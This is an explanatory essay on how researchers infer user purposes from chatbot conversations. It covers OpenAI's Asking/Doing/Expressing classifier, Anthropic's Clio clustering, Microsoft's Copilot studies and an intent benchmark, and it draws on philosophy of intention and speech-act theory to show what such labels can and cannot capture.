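# Inferring a user's underlying purpose from the text of a conversation

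## How chatbot conversations are labelled by purpose

The firms that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude publish figures on how often people use them for purposes such as office work, homework, recipes and company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. That is too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models. A researcher gives a model a conversation and a prompt that sets out some categories of use, then records the category the model returns. A model used this way is called a usage classifier, and the fixed list of categories, with their definitions, is a taxonomy. Some categories cover only what the user typed, while others cover what the user wanted from the conversation, which is harder to determine from a transcript.

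A user might paste a paragraph into a chatbot and type "make this paragraph more formal". The request (what the message literally asks the chatbot to do) is clear, but the purpose (the end the user wants the exchange to serve) could be several things. The user might be applying for a job with a covering letter that sounds too chatty, or finishing an essay due tomorrow. A novelist might need a forged letter that one character will pass off as a solicitor's. Someone with access to a new model might be testing how it handles tone, using whatever paragraph was to hand and with no plans for the reply. All four could type the same words, and the same reply might suit them all.

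The pasted paragraph sometimes helps. If it begins "I am writing to apply for the post of", a reader will guess the job application and will probably be right. But the novelist's forgery could be a letter of application too, and an old covering letter is the sort of thing people paste in to try out a model. Any percentage that claims to describe what people want from AI depends on which of the four purposes a reader can know from the text alone and which they can only guess.

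### From a message to a percentage

Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard published most of their prompts in full, which makes their study useful for seeing how the labelling works. They randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, then took one message from each. They excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, and all Business, Enterprise and Education plans. OpenAI still publishes totals of this kind, and warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out enterprise accounts and its coding product, Codex.

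The share of messages kept in OpenAI's logs varied over the period, so the team weighted the sample to represent each day in proportion to its traffic. OpenAI reports in the data dictionary for the later releases that none of these weights exceeds 1.5, so the correction is small.

Next, an internal language model called Privacy Filter removes details that could identify a person. No researcher saw the messages before or after this step. The filtering may also remove useful evidence, since an email address or a signature is occasionally the best clue to what a letter is for.

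A single message often doesn't contain enough information to classify. In the paper's example, a user types "10 more", which is unclear without the user's previous request for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. The researchers therefore included up to ten earlier messages as context. They also cut each message off at 5,000 characters, because very long inputs can make a model's labels less consistent.

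To identify work-related messages, the researchers then tell the model that it is an internal tool and ask whether the user's last message seems likely to be related to doing some work or employment. They allow two answers and give an example of each, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as likely work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as likely not. They also tell the model not to carry out any instructions in the transcript, presumably because the classifier is the same kind of system as the chatbot. Given a transcript that ends with "make this paragraph more formal", it might otherwise return a formal paragraph.

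The same message also goes through other prompts. One sorts it into Asking, Doing or Expressing (roughly, seeking information or advice, requesting an output, and neither of these). Another assigns it one of 24 topics, which the researchers later combine into seven groups. Another matches it to one of 332 work activities from O*NET, a job-characteristics survey supported by the US Department of Labor. The last rates how satisfied the user seems.

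The message about the paragraph is mostly easy to label. It fits the Doing category, which lists "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" as an example, and the topic prompt has a category for editing text that the user provides. Neither label distinguishes the job applicant from the novelist. The topic label can also put job applicants in different categories, because the prompt lists "help me write a cover letter for a job application" as an example of personal writing. Of these labels, the one for work comes closest to the purpose, but the model can base it only on the pasted paragraph and whatever came before it.

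Each prompt yields one label per message, with no second choice or degree of confidence. The topic prompt includes an "unclear" label for messages where it is hard to tell what the user wants. The main work prompt allows only yes or no, though the team also ran a version with an "uncertain" option.

OpenAI counted 2,627 million messages a day from its consumer users in late June 2025. The classifier put about 73% of the sampled messages outside work, which yields an estimate of 1,911 million non-work messages a day. The two figures appear side by side in the same table, but the first is an exact count and the second carries whatever errors the classifier makes. Chatterji and colleagues write that "we never directly observe the ground truth", because their categories often concern the user's intention. They offer the labels as the best guess a human reader would make about what the messages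 were for.

### Categories that come out of the data

OpenAI's team had to choose its categories before labelling any messages. In December 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had described a system that instead derives its categories from the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) was designed to find uses that nobody had thought to list.

Clio starts by having a model answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user asked the assistant to perform. The model answers in a sentence or so and leaves out private details. Software then turns each of these summaries into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points (the *k* in the name), assigns each summary to its nearest centre, moves each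 centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. Claude receives a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a description. Because thousands of groups are too many to read through, the system gathers them under broader headings, so an analyst can start at a broad heading such as writing assistance and work down to a specific group such as help with a dark comedy. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information. The team estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

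Tamkin and colleagues show the steps on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user pasted a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England, with "(1 Point)" at the end. The summary describes a request to answer multiple-choice questions on history. The conversation is grouped under "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics", and the broadest heading above that covers academic writing, research and educational content. An educational heading is sensible, given the "(1 Point)". But the same group would include a pupil revising at home, a pupil cheating in the test and a teacher checking the answer key, as well as people who write quiz questions.

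Clustering found uses that a committee might well have missed, such as dream interpretation and having the chatbot run a tabletop role-playing game. It is less good for following a trend, because clustering new data can produce different groups, whereas a fixed taxonomy applies the same categories to every month's messages. The groups also depend partly on the method. An analyst picks the number of groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as shading into one another with no clean gaps, so the algorithm creates some of the boundaries. The question used to summarise each conversation matters most. If the summaries describe the task, the clusters are groups of requests, and a purpose can affect them only if a summary happened to mention it.

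Anthropic has since added fixed labels. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported measures made by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether the use was personal, educational or for work. By its June report, Anthropic (2026) had replaced its week-long samples with continuous daily ones. It was also sorting conversations into more than 30 types of output, from recipes to database queries, while keeping clusters of requests for finer detail. Anthropic acknowledges in the June report that the output labels are limited: "What an output is doesn't tell you what it's for". OpenAI has kept the labels Asking, Doing and Expressing. Its Signals page, updated in October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026.

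### Where the totals go

Chatterji and colleagues take the faster growth of non-work messages as a sign that the welfare gains from generative AI could be substantial. They take the large share of Asking messages as support for the view that ChatGPT creates value chiefly by helping people make decisions. Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in their data, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to that study's restriction to queries with a possible link to an occupation. Some of the gap may also come from the labelling, because the two studies used different classifiers and taxonomies.

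*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the newer data as a free download for anyone to use in research. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* presents Signals as a way to get good data to researchers and policymakers. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) hopes that its own index will give both groups time to prepare for AI's economic effects.

People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat these figures. The news site Tech Digest reported that information-seeking had grown from 14% of ChatGPT conversations to 24% in the year to July 2025, without mentioning in that sentence that a classifier had labelled the conversations. If a classifier's mistakes fall evenly across categories, they have little effect on the totals. But if it labels every forged letter written for a novel as business correspondence, the totals will be biased, and a larger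 sample won't correct them.

### WildChat, annotators and the measures of agreement

OpenAI's researchers had barred themselves from reading their own users' messages, so they used messages from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) to check their classifier. The WildChat team had put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and demonstrations. Users needed no account, but they had to accept terms on the collection and sharing of their data and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish it. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, with a little over half of the exchanges in English. Before release, they removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, and scrambled the internet addresses.

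Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users were unusual. Most probably had some connection with IT, many may have followed links on Reddit, and the anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to type things they would not type under their own names. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged over 10% of user messages as toxic. Tamkin and colleagues also noticed many requests for image-generation prompts. A classifier that does well on WildChat has therefore been tested on people who differ from ChatGPT's ordinary users and who had agreed, before typing anything, that their conversations could be published.

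A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only its conversations from before September 2024, because the later months contain huge spikes in daily traffic that don't look like people chatting.

The people who read and label such messages are annotators. They are usually not the users who wrote them; OpenAI used its own staff. The simplest way to compare two annotators is to count how often they agree, but that flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would agree fairly often too. Kappa corrects for this:

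κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of items on which two annotators would match if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. In an invented example, two annotators each label two batches of 100 messages as work or not work. About half of the messages in the first batch are work, while work is rare in the second.

| | Half the messages are work | Work is rare |
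|---|---|---|
| Both choose "work" | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first chooses "work" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second chooses "work" | 10 | 10 |
| Both choose "not work" | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of 100 messages in both batches, but kappa differs because chance agreement does. In the half-work batch, each annotator labels 50 messages "work", so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the batch where work is rare, each labels 15 messages "work", so chance agreement rises to 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 and kappa falls to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more. A model can replace one of the human annotators.

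Precision and recall, unlike kappa, require a correct answer to compare labels against. Suppose 20 out of 100 messages come from people writing fiction, and a classifier labels 25 messages "fiction", 15 of them correctly. Its precision is the share of its fiction labels that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall is the share of the real fiction messages that it found, 15 out of 20, or 75%. It would report fiction as 25% of use when the true figure is 20%. A classifier that labelled only 20 messages as fiction, again with 15 correct, would get the total right but still mislabel ten messages, five as fiction and five as something else.

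Only the users know which 20 messages in that example were really for fiction, and WildChat has no accounts, so no one can ask them. Chatterji and colleagues treated the label that most of their annotators chose as the right answer.

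## The request, the goal behind it, and the reason for the goal

Two annotators can label the same message differently and both be right. Given a covering letter and the words "make this paragraph more formal", one might write that the user is editing text and the other that she is applying for a job. Both labels are true, but the annotators are answering different questions, and we can't judge whether a label is correct until we know which question the annotator was supposed to answer.

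### One action, several true descriptions

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe studied a similar problem in *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In her main example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump that replenishes a house's water supply, and the water will poison the people inside. The entry on intention in the Routledge encyclopedia of philosophy presents part of this as a dialogue: he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is replenishing the supply. Each answer describes the same movement in wider terms. Anscombe orders the descriptions so that each one gives an intention in the action as the previous one described it.

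The same questions apply to the job applicant's message. She types those words to get a more formal version of the paragraph, which she wants for her covering letter. The letter is for a finance job at a museum, and she wants that job because the museum is near her father, who is ill. It would be odd to ask what she wants to be near her father *for*. Anscombe calls an answer of this sort a desirability-characterisation. It describes what seems good to the person about something, and the series of "What for?" questions ends there.

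| Level | Job applicant | Novelist |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "make this paragraph more formal" | "make this paragraph more formal" |
| Act requested | Rewrite the paragraph in a formal style | Rewrite the paragraph in a formal style |
| Immediate use of the output | Put it in a covering letter | Put it in a chapter, as a forged letter |
| Further goal | Get the museum job | Finish the novel |
| Motive | Wants to be near her father | Promised a friend she would finish it |

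The request consists of the words and the act, and the purpose includes both the immediate use and the further goal. "For a covering letter" and "to get a job" are therefore both correct statements of the applicant's purpose, so a taxonomy has to specify which of the two it classifies.

Anscombe treats motive as wider than intention, though people often use "motive" and "purpose" interchangeably. Some motives look backwards, as when someone kills a man because he killed her brother. Others put an action in a certain light, as when someone acts out of friendship. Neither kind is something the person is trying to bring about. A tenant might ask a chatbot for a stern letter because her landlord kept her deposit. That explains why she is angry, but she could want the money, an apology or just the satisfaction of sending the letter.

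Anscombe also excludes some true descriptions. If the museum filled the post yesterday, the applicant is polishing a letter for a job that no longer exists. She doesn't know that, so it can't be her purpose. Foreseeing a result isn't enough either. Anscombe imagines the man at the pump knowing about the poison but saying that he didn't care and was only doing his job. Given that answer, he didn't intend the poisoning, in her sense. Similarly, an office assistant who tidies up a misleading letter for a manager may know that it will mislead people without aiming to mislead them.

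A person can also answer "Why?" with "For no particular reason". Anscombe accepts this answer and still counts the action as intentional. Someone waiting for a bus might ask for a limerick about a heron and have nothing further in mind. The request is clear, but a classifier that must assign a purpose to every message will assign one to this message even if there is none.

### How hearers get from words to acts

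Sometimes even the request itself has to be inferred. A user who has just received a draft may type "it's too long", which is literally a comment, not an instruction. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. On his account, hearers assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant. A mere comment on length would be pointless here, so the hearer infers that the user is asking for a shorter draft.

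The philosopher John Searle examined indirect speech acts, in which someone performs one speech act by way of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about the hearer's abilities. At a dinner table the speaker already knows the answer, so the hearer takes it as a request. The literal question still matters, because the hearer can comply only if the answer is yes. *A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts* has a less direct example, "My toe is turning blue", said to someone standing on the speaker's foot.

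In 1980, Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, turned this kind of reasoning into rules that a computer could follow. They tested the rules in a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station. The program treats an utterance as one step in a plan and tries to reconstruct the rest. Perrault and Allen set out the inferences in full for "Do you know the secret?". With a departure time in place of the secret, the clerk's reasoning about "Do you know when the train leaves?" goes like this:

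1. The traveller has literally asked the clerk to say whether he knows the departure time.
2. People who want an action usually want its effects. The effect of an answer would be that she knows whether the clerk knows the time, so she presumably wants that.
3. Someone who wants to know whether a thing is true may want it to be true. She may want the clerk to know the time.
4. The clerk can only tell her the time if he knows it. If she wants him to know it, she may want him to tell her.
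5. A speaker makes a request by getting the hearer to recognise what she wants done. The clerk concludes that she has requested the departure time.

None of these steps is certain. A parent leaving a child at the station could ask the same question and want only a "yes". The program therefore rates the possible plans. It lowers the rating of a plan that needs someone to do something they can't, or that would bring about something already true. If several incompatible inferences are possible from the same point, it divides the rating among them. Before looking at the pasted paragraph, such a program would have to divide its rating among the plans of all four users who might have typed "make this paragraph more formal".

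The setting also helps the clerk. The program can work forwards from the utterance and backwards from goals it already expects, and Perrault and Allen chose a railway station partly because its patrons have a limited set of goals. A traveller who asks for a departure time probably means to catch the train or to see somebody off. A general chatbot has no comparable short list. Expectations can also rule out interpreting an utterance as a request. Perrault and Allen imagine someone entering a room of job candidates and asking each one, "Can you write a sort/merge?" In that setting the question isn't a request for the code, though the same words typed into a chatbot usually would be.

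Reasoning about a speaker's goals doesn't fully explain how people recognize requests. "Are you able to reach the salt?" has much the same literal meaning as "Can you reach the salt?", but only the second normally works as a request. Perrault and Allen admit that their rules don't capture this difference. Understanding a request seems to depend partly on knowing which phrases people conventionally use to make one. Language models' training data contains many of these phrases, which probably helps the models identify requests.

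The same experience helps less with purposes, and Grice's account of meaning suggests why. As Perrault and Allen summarise it, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. In one of Grice's examples, a man throws a coin out of the window so that a greedy visitor will run out after it. He hasn't told the visitor to leave, and his plan works even if the visitor never realises that the man wants him gone. A request, however, fails if the audience doesn't recognise it. The applicant has to make clear to the chatbot that she wants formal prose, but it can rewrite the paragraph without any information about the museum.

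Hearers can infer purposes that nobody has communicated. In Perrault and Allen's example, a customer asks "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has guessed that the customer wants steaks, and has decided to fetch them. This is a good guess in a shop, but the customer may not have intended the clerk to make it, and if so had no reason to choose words that would make it reliable. Users have a reason to state a purpose mainly when they think it will improve the reply, so the purposes stated in transcripts may not be representative.

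### Why librarians ask instead of guessing

Librarians were dealing with this long before chatbots. For a study published in 1968, Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, taped interviews with librarians and information specialists about how they find out what people want. He describes four levels of information need:

- The *visceral* need is real but unexpressed, and may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction.
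- The *conscious* need is a description in the person's own head, probably ambiguous and rambling.
- The *formalized* need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The *compromised* need is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to suit what its files can deliver.

These levels describe how a need gets put into words, whereas Anscombe's chain describes what each action is for. The applicant could pass through all four. She feels uneasy because nobody replies to her applications. She begins to think that something is wrong with how her letters sound, and then decides that the second paragraph is too chatty. Finally she types "make this paragraph more formal", which is something a chatbot can do. Her message doesn't mention the unanswered applications, and the tone may never have been the problem. At the visceral stage she may not yet have a purpose she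 could state, and some purposes take shape only during the conversation.

Taylor's librarians try to work backwards from the compromised question. They find out about the subject, the inquirer's objective and motivation, his background, how the question fits the library's files, and what sort of answer he would accept. Taylor considers the objective and motivation probably the most critical of the five. He writes that inquirers often can't define what they want, but can discuss why they need it.

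His examples show how far a request can be from the need. One person asked for an address from a directory and ended up with a search on moulds. A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another person wanted to check whether a certain place existed, and the librarian ended up looking for information on rat repellents, which would have been hard to guess from the place name. One librarian described the job in such cases as "to help him decide what it is he wants".

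One interviewee told Taylor that having the question in writing "doesn't help one bit", because writing gives no feedback. A usage classifier has only the written conversation, which it reads after the user has gone, so it can use any explanation the user gave but can't ask for one.

Many people who ask for an address just want the address, and Taylor's evidence doesn't show how often requests mislead. He says that no quantitative data on the process existed. He also chose specialist libraries partly because their users brought substantive questions, and librarians presumably remember the surprising cases best.

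### Which level each label reaches

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, classifies the user's goal and the AI's action separately. It draws on about 100,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. The study describes the conversations using work activities from O*NET, the jobs survey that OpenAI also used.

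Suppose an office manager asks Copilot why two columns of expenses have different totals. Her goal is to get the accounts right, which is financial work. Copilot explains where to look for the error, so its action is advising. If Microsoft recorded only the advice, it would leave the accounting work out of its figures, and recording only the goal would suggest that Copilot had done the accounts.

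*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) finds the same kind of difference in a version of Copilot that Microsoft sells to organisations. User goals lean towards gathering data and information, financial work and administrative tasks, while Copilot's actions are mostly advising, assisting and providing information. Researchers studying what people use Copilot for therefore need different columns of the data from those studying which tasks it performs.

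Anscombe describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake, but the detective should still write "margarine". Someone labeling the AI's action records what happened, as the detective does, while someone labeling the user's goal has to try to infer the shopping list from what is in the basket.

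Microsoft's "user goal" can record that the office manager is doing financial work, but not that she is preparing for an audit or suspects a colleague of stealing. Since O*NET describes jobs, a retired couple checking their household bills could also be labeled with an activity written for an accounts department.

Another approach labels the request and the motive separately. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which each message has exactly one of 12 explicit intent labels and one of eight latent intent labels. Explicit intent is what the user is asking the assistant to do at that point, such as "Information Seeking" or "Task Completion". Latent intent is the user's deeper psychological reason for having the conversation. For example, a message can combine "Information Seeking" with a "Need for Security".

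A language model simulates the users in this benchmark. It receives a character description, a topic, a starting emotion and a goal, then writes the user's messages and supplies the correct labels. Gong and colleagues had 17 models each guess those labels in 200 conversations. Half the characters came from demographic profiles and half from descriptions based on long conversations with real users.

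The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, matched 80% of the latent intent labels for characters based on conversations and 58% for those based on demographics. Its scores for explicit intent were 80% and 55%, so it labeled the request no more accurately than the motive. This is surprising if requests are stated in the text and motives aren't. Overlapping categories may be part of the reason. A user choosing between two flats could plausibly be "Seeking Advice", wanting "Decision Support" or asking for "Analysis & Comparison", but only one label counts as correct.

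The 80% is not a reliable success rate for reading real people's motives. The simulator produces both the message and the official answer, so the message may contain clues that a real user would leave out. The prompt printed in the paper also gives the models only seven of the eight latent categories, omitting "Identity Exploration".

The model Seed-2.0-Lite correctly inferred only 8% of the characters' hidden labels from conversations, which is worse than picking one of eight at random. Yet according to an AI judge, it helped the simulated user reach the goal in 89% of those conversations. A satisfactory reply is therefore weak evidence that the model identified the user's motive.

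All eight latent categories are psychological needs, such as stress relief, validation or companionship. The explicit labels cover the request and the latent labels cover the motive, but neither covers the purpose in between, such as the museum job. The benchmark gives each simulated user a one-sentence final goal, which is closer to a purpose, but the models don't have to name it.

The next table shows how the labels apply to the applicant's message. The entries in the middle column are illustrations, not classifier output.

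| Label | Possible result for the applicant | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's topic | Editing text that the user provides | Act requested |
| Asking, Doing or Expressing | Doing | Act requested |
| Anthropic's type of output | Letter | Act requested |
| Clio's clusters of tasks | Rewriting text in a formal style | Act requested, or a purpose that the summary mentions |
| Microsoft's user goal | Editing documents | Act requested, sometimes immediate use |
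| Microsoft's AI action | Editing documents | What the chatbot does |
| OpenAI's work label | Work | Further goal, in two broad groups |
| Explicit intent | Task Completion | Act requested |
| Latent intent | Need for Security | Motive |

The final column gives the level each label describes, though the label may be wrong. The wording of this message is enough to support "Doing". To assign "Need for Security", the classifier would have to guess the applicant's motive, and the guess would be wrong, since she wants to be near her father.

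### Several purposes at once

It is hard to argue that every request has one true purpose. The applicant, for example, wants both a covering letter and a job, and neither purpose cancels the other. Nor is the last purpose in the chain clearly the true one. Anscombe criticises Aristotle's proof that a person's actions must have a final end, and she stresses that a series of "What for?" questions can stop at many kinds of good. Recording only the last purpose would also turn a survey of chatbot use into a survey of what people value in life, because the applicant's entry would be "be near her father" instead of the covering letter.

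The case is harder when one request serves two separate chains of goals. Anscombe's man does other things with the pump handle while he pumps the water. Similarly, a teacher might ask for ten questions on the causes of the American Revolution because she needs a quiz for Monday and because she wants to revise the period herself. Neither goal is a means to the other, so "work" and "learning" are both accurate descriptions at the same level.

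One of Anscombe's conditions on acting for a purpose helps to separate the two. A person can't do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the first won't bring about the second. Once the teacher knows that the school has cancelled Monday's lesson, she can't keep asking for questions in order to have a quiz that day. If she still asks for them, she had another purpose as well. To apply this test, someone has to tell her about the cancellation and see what she does, which is rarely possible with a transcript.

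Someone who holds the single-purpose view could look for the *main* purpose, the one without which the user wouldn't have written. This test sometimes works, but it fails if the teacher would have sent the message for either reason alone, because then neither was necessary. It also fails if each reason was too weak by itself, because then both were necessary. There may not always be a fact about which purpose matters more, but a classifier that returns one label has to pick one anyway.

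The choice of how to label messages with two purposes can change the totals even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 messages, 50 are only for work, 30 are only for learning and 20 are for both. Counting the mixed messages as work gives 70% work and 30% learning, while counting them as learning gives 50% each. Allowing two labels gives 70% work and 50% learning, which add up to 120% because 20 messages count twice. All three results are accurate as long as readers know which rule was used.

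A single utterance can also perform more than one act. Perrault and Allen note that someone who says "I want you to pass the salt" may be both informing the hearer of a wish and making a request. Their rules favour the request, but their definitions allow both. Similarly, a user who types "I've rewritten this three times and it still sounds childish" may be both complaining and asking for help. If each message gets only one label, the label will miss either the complaint or the request.

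Sometimes a person makes a request for someone else, and the two have different purposes. One of Taylor's librarians described able researchers who came on behalf of someone senior, such as a vice president for research, and often didn't know why he wanted the information. A manager's assistant who pastes in the manager's paragraph is in much the same position. The assistant wants to finish before lunch, while the manager may want to reassure an investor. The definition used here counts the assistant's purpose, because the assistant is the user, even though the paragraph will mostly contain evidence of the manager's.

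## Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI calls Asking, Doing and Expressing categories of user intent, which makes them sound like purposes. In their classification prompt, Chatterji and colleagues define each category in a few lines, with five examples each for Asking and Doing and none for Expressing.

| Category | Definition in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | The user seeks information or advice, to be better informed or make better decisions at work, at school or in personal life | Who was president after Lincoln; how to create a budget for this quarter; last year's inflation rate; how correlation differs from causation; what to look for in a health plan |
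| Doing | The user wants ChatGPT to perform a task, including any request for output that the model mostly creates | Make an email more formal; draft a report on uses of ChatGPT; put a project timeline in a table; extract companies, people and dates from a text; write the setup files for an app |
| Expressing | The user asks neither for information nor for a task | None |

The split between Asking and Doing follows two ways economists model work. Doing corresponds to task-based models, which treat a job as a bundle of tasks, so a machine that drafts reports takes over one of them. In problem-solving models, which correspond to Asking, a job is a series of problems, and workers do better when they can consult someone who knows more. Chatterji and colleagues describe Doing messages as delivering output that can go into a production process. Asking messages support a decision but don't directly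 produce such output. Expressing messages have little or no economic content, in their view.

An office manager who has to set a quarterly budget could use ChatGPT in either way. If it fills in the spreadsheet, her employer can use it as it stands. If ChatGPT explains how to set a budget, she still has to produce one, but hers may be better. Chatterji and colleagues find their results most consistent with a model by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamas, in which AI can be a co-worker that produces output or a co-pilot that advises a human.

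### How the shares have moved

Over the whole sample, from May 2024 to June 2025, the classifier labelled 49% of messages Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Among work-related messages, about 56% were Doing, 35% Asking and 9% Expressing. Doing messages about writing made up nearly 35% of all work-related messages.

In July 2024, Asking and Doing each made up about 46% of messages, and Expressing just under 8%. By late June 2025, Doing had dropped to 34.6%, while Asking had risen to 51.6% and Expressing to 13.8%. Even so, the number of Doing messages must have more than tripled, because ChatGPT's total traffic grew more than fivefold over roughly the same period. Expressing messages grew more than eightfold.

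A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) described a shift in the other direction, with the technology "moving beyond answers and into action". Its main statistic is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside work, where Asking is still the largest category. This compares two settings, so it can't show a change over time. There was already a gap in the 2024–25 data, when Doing made up 56% of work messages and, by a rough calculation from the published shares, about 30% of non-work messages.

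The large Asking share is also weaker evidence for decision support than it appears. The definition covers people who want to be better informed or to make better decisions, so the label doesn't separate curiosity from a pending decision. The first example of Asking in the prompt is "Who was president after Lincoln?", and someone who types that may have no decision to make. Chatterji and colleagues have better evidence from a smaller sample of users with known occupations. Asking makes up 47% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs, compared with 32% from people in non-professional jobs. The gap shrinks but remains after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. This is consistent with people asking more when their work depends on judgement, although some of those in computer-related jobs are probably just looking up syntax.

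### The same goal under different labels

Chatterji and colleagues designed the classifier to measure the type of output the user hopes to receive. The act requested is one level of purpose, and the classifier can put people with the same further goal in different categories.

Suppose two people are applying for the museum job. One types "how do I write a cover letter?", which is Asking, like the question about creating a budget. The other types "write my cover letter", which is Doing. Both want a letter that will get them the job. The labels show how much of the writing each applicant has handed to the chatbot, which is useful to an economist who studies automation, but they don't show what either applicant is trying to achieve.

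The labels can be wrong even about who writes the final text. An applicant may request a complete letter to see how such letters usually go, then write her own from scratch. Her message counts as Doing, though she used the output as advice. Another applicant may ask "What would be a good opening sentence?", which looks like Asking, and paste the answer into his letter unchanged. The economic distinction depends on how people use a reply, and they usually use it outside the chat.

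Requests for code raise the same difficulty. A student might type "write a function that reverses a list" to study the function before an exam, while a developer might type it because he needs the function for a program. Both messages are Doing. If the student had asked how such a function works, her message would have been Asking, though her purpose would have been the same. *WildSEEK* (2026), which evaluates language models on information-seeking, has a separate coding category that excludes purely conceptual questions. Its coding figures therefore omit "how does a loop work?" but include the student's request.

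Sometimes even the kind of output is unclear. The user who wanted three cultural activities to do with teenagers, and then "10 more", was asking the model to write a list, which sounds like Doing. But the list is also advice on how to spend a weekend, which sounds like Asking. OpenAI's classifier agreed fairly well with the company's own annotators (a kappa of 0.74), but most of the disagreement was between these two categories, and the classifier chose Doing somewhat more often than the annotators did.

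Other researchers separate asking from doing differently. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a language-model platform, sorts conversations into Task Execution, Socialization and Knowledge Exploration. In one hard case, a user writes "Give me a detailed prompt for generating cinematic portraits of a young man". The researchers count this as Knowledge Exploration because the user wants guidance for making the portraits later. Under OpenAI's wording it looks like Doing, because the user wants a piece of text and the model writes it. Both decisions are defensible, since OpenAI's definition considers only the requested text, while the other team considered what the user wanted it for.

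A worry followed by a question is easier to classify in principle. Someone might write, "My father has had a cough for three weeks and I'm frightened. Should he see a doctor?" OpenAI's prompt reserves Expressing for messages that ask for nothing, so this message counts as Asking.

Users don't always ask the question they want answered. One of OpenAI's examples for its topic classifier is "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do." Literally, the user is only describing a situation. Most people would infer a request for advice, just as they infer a request for salt from "Can you pass the salt?", but the user might only want sympathy. Another example, "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?", does contain a question, but OpenAI's topic prompt puts it under greetings and chitchat, presumably because the user doesn't need the information.

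### What falls under Expressing

Chatterji and colleagues describe Expressing in three different ways. Their introduction refers to users who voice views or feelings without seeking information or action. The prompt covers anyone who asks for neither information nor a task, whatever else they write. The conclusion describes Expressing messages as having no clear intent. Some short messages fit one description and not another:

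| Message | Asks for nothing | Voices a view or feeling | Has no clear intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so happy about my promotion!" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Hola." | Yes | No | No |
| "ok, got it" | Yes | No | No |
| Half a word, sent by accident | Yes | No | Yes |

The classifier received only the wording about asking for nothing, and all four messages count as Expressing under that wording. It also received the category's name, which may have biased it towards feelings. The paper's conclusion gives the Expressing share as 1%, but the introduction and results give 11%. The three shares add up to 100% only with 11%, so the 1% is presumably a misprint.

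Personal talk probably doesn't account for most of the 11% of messages labelled Expressing. OpenAI's topic classifier puts 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role-play. Even if all of those messages were Expressing, they would make up only about a fifth of the category. People do voice feelings while discussing other topics, such as their health. But Expressing also covers 9% of work messages, and these seem more likely to be thanks, acknowledgements and documents pasted in without an instruction than expressions of feeling.

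OpenAI still uses both kinds of definition. Its February report on the Signals data (OpenAI, 2026) repeats the negative wording from the prompt, while its Signals data page defines Expressing as voicing views or feelings to ChatGPT without seeking information or action. The same share means something different under each definition. The United Nations University infographic *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* describes the 11% as "sharing views or feelings", so its readers could easily conclude that users are confiding in ChatGPT in one message out of nine.

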